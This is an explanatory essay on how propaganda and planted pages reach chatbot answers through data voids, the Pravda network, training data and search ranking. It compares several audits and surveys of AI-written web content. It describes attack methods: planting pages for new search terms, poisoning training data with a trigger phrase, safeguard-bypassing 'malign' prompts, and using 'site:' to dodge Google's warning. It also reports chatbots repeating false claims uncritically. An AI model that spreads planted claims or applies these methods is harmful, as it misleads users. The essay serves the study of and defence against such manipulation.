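Generative engine optimisation made no detectable difference. In a preliminary study of ChatGPT's search logs, the researchers had compared 15 features of web pages. ChatGPT was more likely to retrieve and cite pages with accurate technical terms, statistics and citations, and less likely to retrieve and cite pages with fluent prose. The researchers put five promising features, including these three, into 46 of the planted pages and left them out of the other ten. A plausible reason they had no detectable effect is that such features help a page beat its rivals, and a page in a void has few rivals. With only ten pages without the features, the study could have missed a small benefit.

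Users could do little to protect themselves by changing the tone of their questions or switching engines. The planted page appeared in 34% of answers to excited questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 28% of answers to sceptical ones. These differences could be due to chance. The three engines had similar overall rates. When the researchers added two more phrases from the planted page to the neutral questions, the rate rose from 31% to 39%. That rise could also be due to chance, but it suggests that propagandists gain by teaching their audience more of the page's phrases.

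Of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page, 40 (26.8%) expressed some doubt about it. Doubt was most common in answers to sceptical questions (41%), compared with 25% for excited questions and 16% for neutral ones. The headline figure of 31% counts an answer as a success for the attacker even if it cites the page only to question it. Excluding the answers that expressed doubt leaves 109, or 22% of the total, that passed on the page or its content without any warning.

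### What the experiment leaves open

To avoid misleading real people, Guerra and colleagues invented every person and organisation on the pages, never promoted the pages, and took them offline after the test. They also discarded a made-up medical regimen and conspiracy theories about vaccine side effects. They told OpenAI that ChatGPT's website exposed the model's search queries and the pages it retrieved to any user who opened the browser's developer tools. OpenAI removed some of the exposed data but said it showed the queries and page lists intentionally.

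These precautions make the results harder to apply to real disinformation. An engine that repeats a harmless story about red aircraft might be less likely to repeat a story about vaccines. But a propagandist could publish dozens of pages that support one another, so the researchers call their figures a lower bound.

That description applies only to people who already have the planted term in mind. The researchers did not ask broad questions, such as which supplements are safe for children, where a planted page would have to compete with thousands of others. They also did not test false pages on well-covered subjects for comparison, so they could not measure how much of the success came from the void. Some researchers still think voids explain why chatbots cite Kremlin-linked sites.

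### An invented disease and imitation local news

In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania, supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing the eyes too much. Tangermann explains in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the team uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, where scientists share papers before peer review. The team wanted to see whether language models would treat the disease as real.

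The papers were full of clues that the disease was invented. Their authors and affiliations did not exist, and they listed funding from the "University of Fellowship of the Ring" and the "Galactic Triad", according to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot still presented the disease as genuine, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents.

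Bixonimania is a clear example of a strategic new term, because no other page could have contradicted the papers when they first appeared. The preprint server also made them look more respectable than a new website would have. A chatbot could have learned the word in training or retrieved the papers when somebody asked, and a patient would see much the same answer either way.

The papers also fooled people. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at a medical institute in India cited them in an article in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted it. The case shows that the trick can work but not how often, so it can't be compared with the 31% rate in Guerra and colleagues' experiment.

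Elections can also leave voids, because few outlets cover a single congressional district closely. In October 2026 the American broadcaster NPR reported that ChatGPT had cited sites posing as local news in about half of its answers to test questions about close House races. Google's products avoided promoting these sites, which suggests that the choice of engine can matter more than it did in Guerra and colleagues' test. Such sites deceive readers about who publishes them, even if every article is accurate. The frequency of ChatGPT's citations is not evidence that the articles were false or written by AI.

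### Warning banners

Google has used three kinds of banner to warn people about voids. The first, introduced in 2020, appears when no page matches the search well. The second, from 2021, appears when results are changing quickly, as they do after a news event. The third, from 2022, appears when results are low-quality and is the most relevant to disinformation. It warns that some results "may not have reliable information on this topic".

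Robertson, Williams and colleagues audited Google's warning banners in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*. They collected 1.4 million searches that people had shared on social media, often with encouragement to try them, and ran each one in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. These are a good sample of the kind of searches that propagandists use to steer people, though not of typical searches.

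About 1% of the searches produced a banner, and around 98% of those banners warned only of a poor match. The low-quality banner appeared for 301 searches in the first round, 221 in the second and none in the third. Google also applied it inconsistently, as 154 of the 301 searches had lost it by the second round. Some turnover was natural, since only about 36% of the pages that Google returned for a search in October still appeared in March.

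To see whether changing results explained the inconsistency, the researchers repeated the 301 searches 73 times in June 2024, about four hours apart. On average, 3.2% of the searches that had a banner in one round lost it by the next, even when the results were almost the same. The researchers found no set of pages that reliably triggered the banner.

Users can avoid Google's low-quality banner by restricting a search to one site, which they do by adding "site:" and the site's address. In the study, none of the searches that used this or a similar command produced the banner, including one for "covid vaccine detox" restricted to Natural News, a site with a quality score of zero. A propagandist who tells people to search this way can therefore choose which site they see and prevent the warning from appearing.

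The low-quality banner disappeared in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Robertson and colleagues concluded that Google had probably stopped using it. Google updated its ranking that month, but the results do not seem to have improved enough to make the banner unnecessary. The average quality score of the sites in the results, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.78 to 0.79 over the whole study, and many searches that had once shown the banner still returned poor sites. For example, a search for "vril lizards droning process" returned pages about mythical parasitic lizards.

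Even before that, the banner covered only a small share of the voids. The researchers trained a model on the searches that had received the banner, and it identified 29 to 58 times as many low-quality voids as Google had marked. Because the model learned from Google's own choices, the figure mostly measures how many similar searches Google left unmarked. A simpler method, based only on the average quality of the sites, found a comparable number.

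### Filling the gap

A banner does not add reliable pages to a data void. Golebiewski and boyd argue that if search engines deleted the bad pages, new ones would soon replace them, so somebody has to publish good ones. They organised events where comedians, campaigners and other writers planned material for particular voids.

Publishing reliable pages works better for some voids than for others. Search companies can find known problematic queries and outdated terms and encourage people to write about them. But nobody can write about a shooting before it happens, or debunk a phrase before its inventors release it. Debunking can also spread the phrase, as CNN's interview with Hogg did.

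AI answer engines could do more than a banner, because they can describe how weak the evidence for a particular claim is. Guerra and colleagues recommend that these engines flag claims with little support. But an honest page can be as isolated as a planted one. If a small town's only newspaper breaks a story, an answer engine will find a single source for it, as it did for the red aircraft.

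## The Pravda network and the dispute over feeding propaganda to chatbots

Guerra and colleagues knew what their planted pages were for because they had written them. With the Pravda network, a set of near-identical websites that automatically republish pro-Russian material, outsiders have to infer the purpose. *Pravda* is Russian for "truth". DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) notes that the sites have no connection with the Russian media outlets of that name. (DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.)

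Many researchers believe the Pravda network exists to influence chatbots, a practice they call LLM grooming. Others think chatbots cite it mainly because no better sources cover the subject.

### What the network publishes

The French agency VIGINUM was the first to describe the network. Its analysts began with one French site and found the others through shared servers, templates and icons. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) lists 193 sites. Of these, 147 were local news portals for places in Russia and Ukraine, the oldest from 2013. Another 41, aimed at Russian speakers in Ukraine, appeared in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion. The last five, from 2023, had "pravda" in their names and addressed readers in western Europe and the United States. Most later research concerns these five sites and their many successors.

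The sites publish nothing original. Software copies posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, then translates them, often badly. One article about Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, called her "The Column". The five newest sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months.

By early 2025 the network had grown to 97 sites on 182 web addresses, according to *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit. The group counted the articles published on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours and estimated that the whole network published more than 3.6 million a year. The estimate is rough because one Serbian-language site supplied over half of the articles in the sample. It is probably also too low, because the site aimed at the United States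 was not in the sample and published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together.

NewsGuard later presented this estimate as 3.6 million articles published in 2024 and wrote that they were "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". Nobody had counted the 2024 articles, and NewsGuard's own test of chatbots found 92 of them.

Other counts differ because some researchers count sites, others count web addresses, and some leave out the older local portals. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, put the total at 5.8 million articles on 87 sites since 2014. VIGINUM has since linked the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

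### Few readers but hundreds of links

Hardly anyone visits the sites. The one aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the 67 Telegram channels linked from the homepages had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search box, their pictures overlap and their homepages sometimes don't scroll. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the most likely audience was the crawlers that collect pages for search engines and for training language models, and coined the term "LLM grooming" for this.

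The researchers also suggested two other motives, which could apply at the same time. The operators may want to saturate the web so that people and other websites come across the material. They may also hope that people who see a claim in several places will start to believe it.

There are reasons to doubt that the sites were meant for a machine audience. The researchers note that the newer sites appeared a few months after ChatGPT's release, but VIGINUM links the expansion to the war in Ukraine. The network's local portals had been running since 2013, too early to have been built for chatbots. A contractor paid by volume would also be likely to produce ugly, neglected pages. And the first five sites did draw visitors, averaging about 31,000 each in November 2023.

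VIGINUM also found that the sites used SEO, which would show that the operators were targeting at least one kind of automated system, search engines. Its evidence was that the French site ranked high for narrow searches but not for general ones such as "France Ukraine". In October 2023, the site ranked first on Google for "leader palestine syndicate". But a page needs little or no SEO to rank first for such an unusual phrase.

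The network has had more success in attracting links. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) found 919 outside websites that linked to it between July 2024 and July 2025. Analysts read one page from each of the 303 sites that published in English. On 81% of these pages, the writer treated the network's article as credible and did not mention where it came from. Only 3% identified it as part of a Russia-aligned operation. The sites that linked to the network uncritically included *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*.

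Search engines give such links more weight than the links to the pro-Kremlin pseudo-think tanks, which came mostly from low-quality sites. ISD warns that even a link in a debunking article can help the network's pages to rank. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles and the Community Notes that users add to posts on X also cite the network. These links show that some writers find the pages useful or don't recognise them as the network's, but not whether anyone arranged for the pages to be found.

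### Two routes into an answer

Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers through training or retrieval. The American Sunlight Project wrote mainly about training. But most tests that people cite as proof of LLM grooming used chatbots that can search the web, so they mainly measured retrieval.

A chatbot that retrieves a page from the Pravda network may leave evidence by citing the page or repeating a detail that appears nowhere else. A researcher can then block the network's addresses, ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes.

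It is harder to detect whether a model was trained on propaganda. If a page is in a public web archive, a developer could have used it but may have filtered it out. A better test is to switch off web search and give the model the first sentence of an article. If it continues the article almost word for word, it was probably trained on the text. The best test is to train one copy of a model with the propaganda and another without it, then compare their answers.

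None of this reveals intent. A chatbot would cite a page in the same way whether its authors had chatbots in mind or not.

### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025) reports a test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Analysts tested each claim with an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" request designed to produce misinformation, which in some cases included instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the claim in just over 33% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48% and did neither in 18%.

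Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reported a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025 they had put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the network. Only four answers used the network's pages to support a false claim.

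The two audits found that chatbots cited the network at fairly similar rates. In NewsGuard's test, 56 answers (12%) linked to the network's false stories, compared with 8% in the later audit. The audits differ on how often chatbots repeat the claims, probably in large part because the questions were worded differently. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots gave a reason, although he had not banned it. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which invites a chatbot to check.

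They also had no equivalent of NewsGuard's malign requests, which made up a third of its test. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for the three prompt styles. Malign requests alone could have produced the 33% total if all of them had succeeded, but some plain questions also elicited false claims. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

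The audits also scored hedged answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim "only with a caveat urging caution". Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Another 20 answers in their audit cited the network but described the claim as unverified or the reports as conflicting. Counting those would raise the rate from 5% to about 10%, so scoring probably explains less of the gap than wording does. The exact effect is unknown because Alyukov and colleagues do not report how many hedged answers cited other sources.

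Differences in the chatbots tested and the date could explain some of the rest. NewsGuard included six chatbots that the later study left out, among them Perplexity and Mistral's Le Chat, but did not publish results for each chatbot. Five of the 13 questions in the later study came from NewsGuard's report, which had been public for almost seven weeks, so the companies had had time to fix those answers and a chatbot could find NewsGuard's debunking online.

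Neither percentage measures how often an ordinary user would encounter a false claim. Alyukov and colleagues collected 416 answers from only 52 pairings of a question with a chatbot, and five of those pairings produced all 34 citations, 28 of them from Copilot. A different set of 13 questions could easily have doubled the rate or brought it close to zero.

Their results also show why a chatbot's repeating a false claim is poor evidence that the network influenced it. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never cited the network. It may have found the claims on other websites, learned them in training or guessed wrong. The same could be true of many answers in NewsGuard's 33%.

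Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for publishing neither its full list of prompts nor its coding scheme. NewsGuard did publish definitions of its three scoring categories, but the complaint about the prompts is fair. NewsGuard does not appear to have replied to the study directly. Its *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (December 2025) reported that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 20% of answers to 30 new prompts about Russian operations. It also promoted, as a remedy, data that NewsGuard licenses to AI companies.

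### Whether a data void rules out grooming

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network because of data voids, not manipulation. If grooming worked, they argue, citations would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. But none of the 96 answers to their three general questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, cited the network. The citations appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

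This is good evidence against the idea that the sheer volume of propaganda has skewed chatbots' answers on every subject. It is less informative about retrieval, because a search engine can find many better pages about NATO and Ukraine. A propagandist who understood search would expect to succeed only on subjects where few others publish. Guerra and colleagues showed that a single planted page can be enough on such subjects.

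The researchers anticipate this objection. They say a network aiming at voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas this one copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the story. But copying costs almost nothing, and a network that republishes everything will also cover obscure subjects, so its operators could fill voids without knowing where they are.

An operation can also create a data void by inventing a person. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Denmark's Defence Command said it had no such instructor. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that the name had previously been associated only with an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, and that several chatbots repeated the story as fact. As with the invented disease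 bixonimania, no earlier page could have contradicted the story.

The two sides are closer than their headlines suggest. McKenzie Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, and her colleague Gordon Crovitz, its co-chief executive, also blames data voids in a commentary, *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody may create a void on purpose.

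How much difference the network makes remains in dispute. It only copies material, so a chatbot can often still find the original article or Telegram post online. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing the network but still repeated the same claims, citing other Russian propaganda sites instead. She takes this as a sign that the claims have saturated the web. It also suggests that other sites could supply the claims to chatbots without the network.

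NewsGuard's figures for saturation are not reliable either. Steven Brill, its other co-chief executive, said that the network had published about 18,000 articles on each of its false claims. That figure appears to be 3.6 million articles divided by the 207 false claims NewsGuard had identified, which assumes that every article repeats one of them. But when the American Sunlight Project read 100 articles from the network's American site, 20 were about a plane crash in Washington.

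### Later audits

*Talking points*, an ISD study (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), tested whether ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek cite Russian sources of any kind when asked about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of the 300 answers cited a source that ISD attributed to the Russian state. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for requests that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links led to the Pravda network. The chatbots were more likely to cite openly state-run outlets such as RT and Sputnik, which the European Union has sanctioned. However, a chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it, and some of the questions all but requested Russian sources.

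Reporters Without Borders found the same weakness in 2026. Its investigation concluded that most chatbots give users access to content from the sanctioned outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

In July 2026 Euronews reported on a study by the British think tank Demos that examined a single sanctioned source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the alleged sponsor of the troll factory's successor FAN, founded it in 2021 as a supposed human rights organisation. Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* explains that the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and questioned five models in English, French and German. One claim was that Ukraine was putting the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

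Of the answers, 16.6% endorsed the claim, repeated it uncritically or treated the foundation's work as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim. OpenAI replied that the model tested, GPT-4.1 mini, had been available only to developers and had since been retired. Mistral distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished product. These are fair objections to applying the figures to the general public, although businesses build their own chatbots on such models.

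The highest rates come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a paper from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites for disinformation risk. GDI commissioned a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects already known to be data voids. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of its 128 answers. Newer models can therefore still repeat such claims, but GDI had picked the questions on which they were most likely to fail.

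| Test | Subject of the questions | Answers | Repeated or supported the claims | Cited the Pravda network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, some in malign requests | 450 | 33% | 12% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions | 416 | 5% | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | The war in Ukraine in general | 300 | Not measured | Two links |
| NewsGuard, December 2025 | False claims from Russian operations | Not stated | 20% | Not stated |
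| Nilsson-Julien, on Demos | 50 claims by one sanctioned group | Not stated | 16.6% | Not applicable |
| GDI | Known data voids | 256 | About 70% | Not stated |

The rates cannot be read as a trend because each team asked different questions and scored the answers differently. A much larger study could settle some of the disagreement about retrieval. *The Pravda Network and its Impacts on Large Language Models*, by Kurek, Bonilla and colleagues, describes a University of Michigan project that gives chatbots headlines from the network, 500 by hand and 10,000 automatically. The project varies whether the headline is original or reworded and whether the user sounds sceptical. If citations drop sharply when the headline is reworded, chatbots are mostly matching phrases that few users would type. The project's abstract gives no results.

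### What is in the training data

The most direct evidence about training data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held 37 articles from the network's English site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share of the archive, as each monthly release contains about two billion items.

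DFRLab also tested whether models had memorised such pages, using Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Given the opening of a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But archiving did not guarantee memorisation, since the model could not reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, a site in Russia's Doppelgänger operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

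Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the test could not show whether any model has learned from the network. DFRLab nevertheless writes that propaganda has "already" compromised training data. The RT result gives this limited support, because it shows that a model memorised a false article, but it does not show that the model would repeat the claim to somebody who asked about laboratories in Ukraine.

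DFRLab also cites a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase found only in those documents. Changing what a model says about a war is much harder, because its training data contains millions of other pages on the subject.

State media have far more pages than the Pravda network in the web data used to train language models. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl made for training language models. The English part of FineWeb includes 8.26 million pages from Russian state media, about 200 times the number of English Pravda pages that DFRLab found in the unfiltered Common Crawl.

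The study's most striking figure concerns who controls the outlets. Among English state-media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The rest came from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. This sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media of both kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages over the same period. Multiplying the figures gives the share of all pages that each kind supplied:

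- Controlled outlets went from 0.39 × 0.36%, or 0.14%, to 0.93 × 0.19%, or 0.18%.
- Independent outlets went from 0.61 × 0.36%, or 0.22%, to 0.07 × 0.19%, or 0.01%.

Controlled outlets gained a little, while independent ones almost disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute the latest change to publishers starting to block crawlers. Gemini could not cite the BBC or Reuters for a similar reason. The result also depends on the definition of control. The study applies 2025 labels to every year, and under these labels the US Agency for Global Media, which includes Voice of America, counts as controlled. With 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

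The shares are much higher in languages with little text online. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the collection and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, mostly through controlled outlets. A government that wants to influence a model in such a language needs far fewer pages than it would in English, and may already have published them for its own citizens.

### Leaked plans

Some Russian propagandists want to influence AI. At a conference in Moscow in January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who runs fake local news sites, said that by promoting Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard quotes the remark in its report on the Pravda network, but Dougan did not say that he ran the network or knew what it was for.

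The leaked files of the Social Design Agency are better evidence of intent, because they are internal plans. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, reviewed 73 files for Bloomberg, dated from May 2023 to April 2026. The agency planned Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks in several countries, to capture search traffic and shape what chatbots say. The leak also includes its plan to "train" six AI platforms with edited German articles. A reference site that looks respectable might attract links and citations that the Pravda network's mass of machine-translated Telegram posts would not.

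Several newsrooms have published parts of the material, and it is not clear which was first with all of it. Baker and Bengani credit Fact Investigation Platform, an Armenian outlet, with the first report on some of the documents. *Projects 2026*, a translation of one planning file published on Khodorkovsky's blog, traces the file to a leak that Delfi Estonia obtained and that the Dossier Center, *Le Monde* and others reported. VSquare also credits Delfi Estonia, which shared its documents with the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The two leaks may contain the same files or only overlap.

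The plans show what the agency hoped to do or told its client it could do. Alyukov and colleagues warn that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and a contractor's count of its own web pages deserves the same caution. The files also do not explain the Pravda network, which researchers have linked to TigerWeb, not the Social Design Agency.

### Other governments

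Siskind (2026) argues in *Russia’s AI Blueprint Exposes an Authoritarian Playbook* that Russia, China and Iran use the same methods. There is good evidence that Chinese state material gets into models, but much less that anyone put it there deliberately. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Waight and others, who found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data. When Waight's team trained models further on this material, the models became more favourable to the Chinese government. Nobody has yet published a controlled comparison of this kind for the Pravda network.

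DFRLab also searched Common Crawl for pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media through sites posing as independent news. Common Crawl had saved many of them, but the ones DFRLab checked contained no article text. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in a reader's browser but that Common Crawl's program does not run. Anyone designing the sites to groom language models would presumably have made sure the articles could be collected. Press releases on the same sites did not depend on JavaScript, and Llama could reproduce one about a Chinese state television documentary on the Iraq War almost word for word.

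State media can also influence answers without a covert network. Li and colleagues gave models articles from different countries' state media and asked them about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards the claims of the country that had published the articles, and the effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments write for foreigners.

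## How many people see this content and whether it changes beliefs

State media can supply thousands of pages to a model's training data, and the Pravda network can publish millions of articles, without changing anyone's beliefs. Before a false page can mislead anyone, an operator has to publish it and a search engine has to index it. The search engine then has to rank it, or an AI answer engine has to retrieve it, and someone has to see the claim and believe it. Most statistics on the subject cover only one of these steps and provide little evidence about the next.

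Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operator publishes 10,000 false articles. Google indexes 4,000 of them, and 1% of those, or 40, reach the first page of results for some phrase. People search for each phrase 500 times, or 20,000 times in total. If one searcher in ten opens the false page and one reader in 20 comes to believe it, the operator has misled 100 people.

A second operator publishes one false article, which a well-known news portal picks up and which appears in the results of 200,000 searches. If the same share of searchers open it and the same share of readers believe it, 20,000 people read it and 1,000 believe it. The second operator has misled ten times as many people as the first, with one ten-thousandth of the articles. The first operator would gain nothing by doubling its output if the new articles only competed with the old ones for the same 40 places. But if an AI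 answer repeated its claims in half of the 20,000 searches, 10,000 people would read them instead of 2,000, without needing to open a page.

### How much of the web AI writes

In the best-known estimate, the SEO firm Graphite put the AI-written share of new English-language articles at 52% in October 2025. Barrett Media's *AI-Generated Articles Now More Than 50% of All Web Stories* (2025) reported this as 52% of "the overall written content on the internet", which is a much larger claim because most of what is online is not new.

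Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* repeated the work with data up to March 2026. It ran a random sample of 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, the public web archive, through three AI detectors. It classed 35.9% of articles as mainly AI-written a year after ChatGPT's release, and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. The share has stayed close to half since early 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) cited this as a sign that AI has not overrun the web. The drop from 52% to 50% is not evidence of a decline, since the new method gives results 3.3 percentage points lower on average than the old one.

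The detectors seem accurate enough for an estimate like this. Each wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the articles published before ChatGPT's release, which were almost certainly written by people. Graphite did not test the detectors on AI drafts that a person had edited.

Pew Research Center, which is not an SEO company, got a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) because it sampled web pages of every kind and age. In July 2026, 10% of the English pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Around 10% of pages on .com addresses showed these signs, compared with about 1% on .edu and .gov addresses.

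Neither organisation checked whether the pages were true, so their counts of AI-written pages treat a recipe the same as an invented scandal. NewsGuard's count of AI content farms is a closer measure of disinformation, though it also includes accurate sites. The pages came from Common Crawl rather than Google's index, so these figures don't measure how many of them a person could have found by searching.

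### What search engines and AI answer engines pick up

For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search phrases in June 2025. It classed 14% of the articles in those results as AI-written, but only 7% of the articles in first place. Among articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited, the share was 18%. Graphite's later *AI Content & Search* found that pages with more than half AI text made up 12% of Google's results, and pages written entirely by AI made up about 3%.

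The detector in the June 2025 study had a false-positive rate of 4.2%, which matters when the measured share is small. If the rate were the same on these search results, the true shares would be closer to 10% overall and 3% for first-place results.

Graphite concludes that AI content does not perform well in search, because AI-written articles make up half of new articles but only 14% of those in Google's results. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Google's results include many articles from before ChatGPT, which would lower the AI share even if Google treated all articles alike. Pew Research Center found signs of AI on under 7% of .com pages in its sample from July 2025. Compared with that figure, AI-written articles were no rarer in Google's results than on the web as a whole, though Pew counted all kinds of pages and used a different detector.

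A second test by Graphite is more convincing. For search phrases that returned both kinds of article, Graphite picked one of each at random, and the human-written article tended to rank higher. This does not show that Google recognises AI text, because AI-written articles may appear more often on new sites with few links. Graphite advises companies on how to attract visitors, so it has a commercial interest in whether cheap articles attract them, but it also asks readers to send data that contradict its findings.

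In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Mowafak Allaham and Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern University put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to the AI answer engines ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real chatbot users. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers extracted the text of 19,154. A detector called Pangram classed about 16% of these as AI-written.

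AI had written 27.8% of the pages that Copilot cited, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's figure is probably too low, because it appears to be a share of all the pages ChatGPT cited, including those whose text the researchers could not read. By topic, AI had written 16.3% of the cited pages on health, 13.3% on the environment and 11.1% on politics. These are also shares of all cited pages, which is why they average less than 16%.

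The true proportion may be higher. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists had exposed as publishers of AI slop, and it classified 31% of them as human-written. Some of those articles may have been written by people, because the journalists had identified sites, not individual articles. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts written by people before ChatGPT.

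An AI-written source may still be accurate. The researchers did not check the accuracy of any page, and the AI-written pages included some on a US government archive of medical papers, a United Nations site and the *Times of India*. A scientist may have used a chatbot to correct the English in an accurate paper. An engine that stopped citing AI text would also still cite false pages written by people. The finding is more worrying because it suggests that AI-written pages are hard to screen out. They came from 1,754 websites, two-thirds of which supplied only one such page, so an engine cannot avoid them by blocking a few sites. None of the 200 AI-written pages that the researchers examined by hand disclosed that AI had written it.

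### Who sees the pages

Traffic depends heavily on rank. In the 2013 click data Williams and Carley cited, only 8% of clicks went to results beyond the first page. A study that collects the top 20 results, as Graphite's did, therefore includes many pages that few searchers would open.

The number of articles a site publishes is a poor guide to its audience, and audiences vary so much that an average across all AI content farms would describe hardly any of them. At the pace researchers recorded in early 2025, the Pravda network's American site would publish about 54,000 articles a month, more than 50 for every visit it received in December 2024. Brown Brothers Media also published in bulk, but on titles that already had readers, and it claimed 50 million page views a month. Only about 3% of the French sites on Jean-Marc Manach's list were among those Google Discover recommended most.

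Graphite did not measure traffic to AI-written articles, though its researchers suspect that these get less than human-written ones.

Visit counts also leave out people who read a claim in an AI answer and never open the source. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a 2022 laboratory experiment, the psychologist Robert Epstein and colleagues asked 421 people to use a mock search engine to decide between two candidates, and showed about half of them an answer box above the results. People with the box opened an average of 3.35 results, compared with 4.25 for those without it. Participants knew they were in a study and had a decision to make, so they probably opened more pages than somebody with a passing question would.

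Many people could now see false chatbot answers. Around half of American adults say they use chatbots, and 24% use them daily, according to Pew Research Center. Far fewer people used them for news in the latest figures from the surveys cited here, 7% in 2025, up from 5% a year earlier. The chatbot audits don't show how many people receive false answers, because researchers chose the questions. Estimating that number would also require data on how often users ask similar questions.

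### Whether rankings change votes

Research on whether search results can change political opinions predates generative AI. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, reported that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more". Their participants read short introductions to the candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then used a mock search engine that put pages favourable to one candidate at the top, and were asked again. In the early experiments, Americans chose between two Australian politicians they barely knew.

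The size of the effect depends on an unusual measure, which Epstein and Robertson call vote manipulation power:

VMP = (*x*′ − *x*) / *x*

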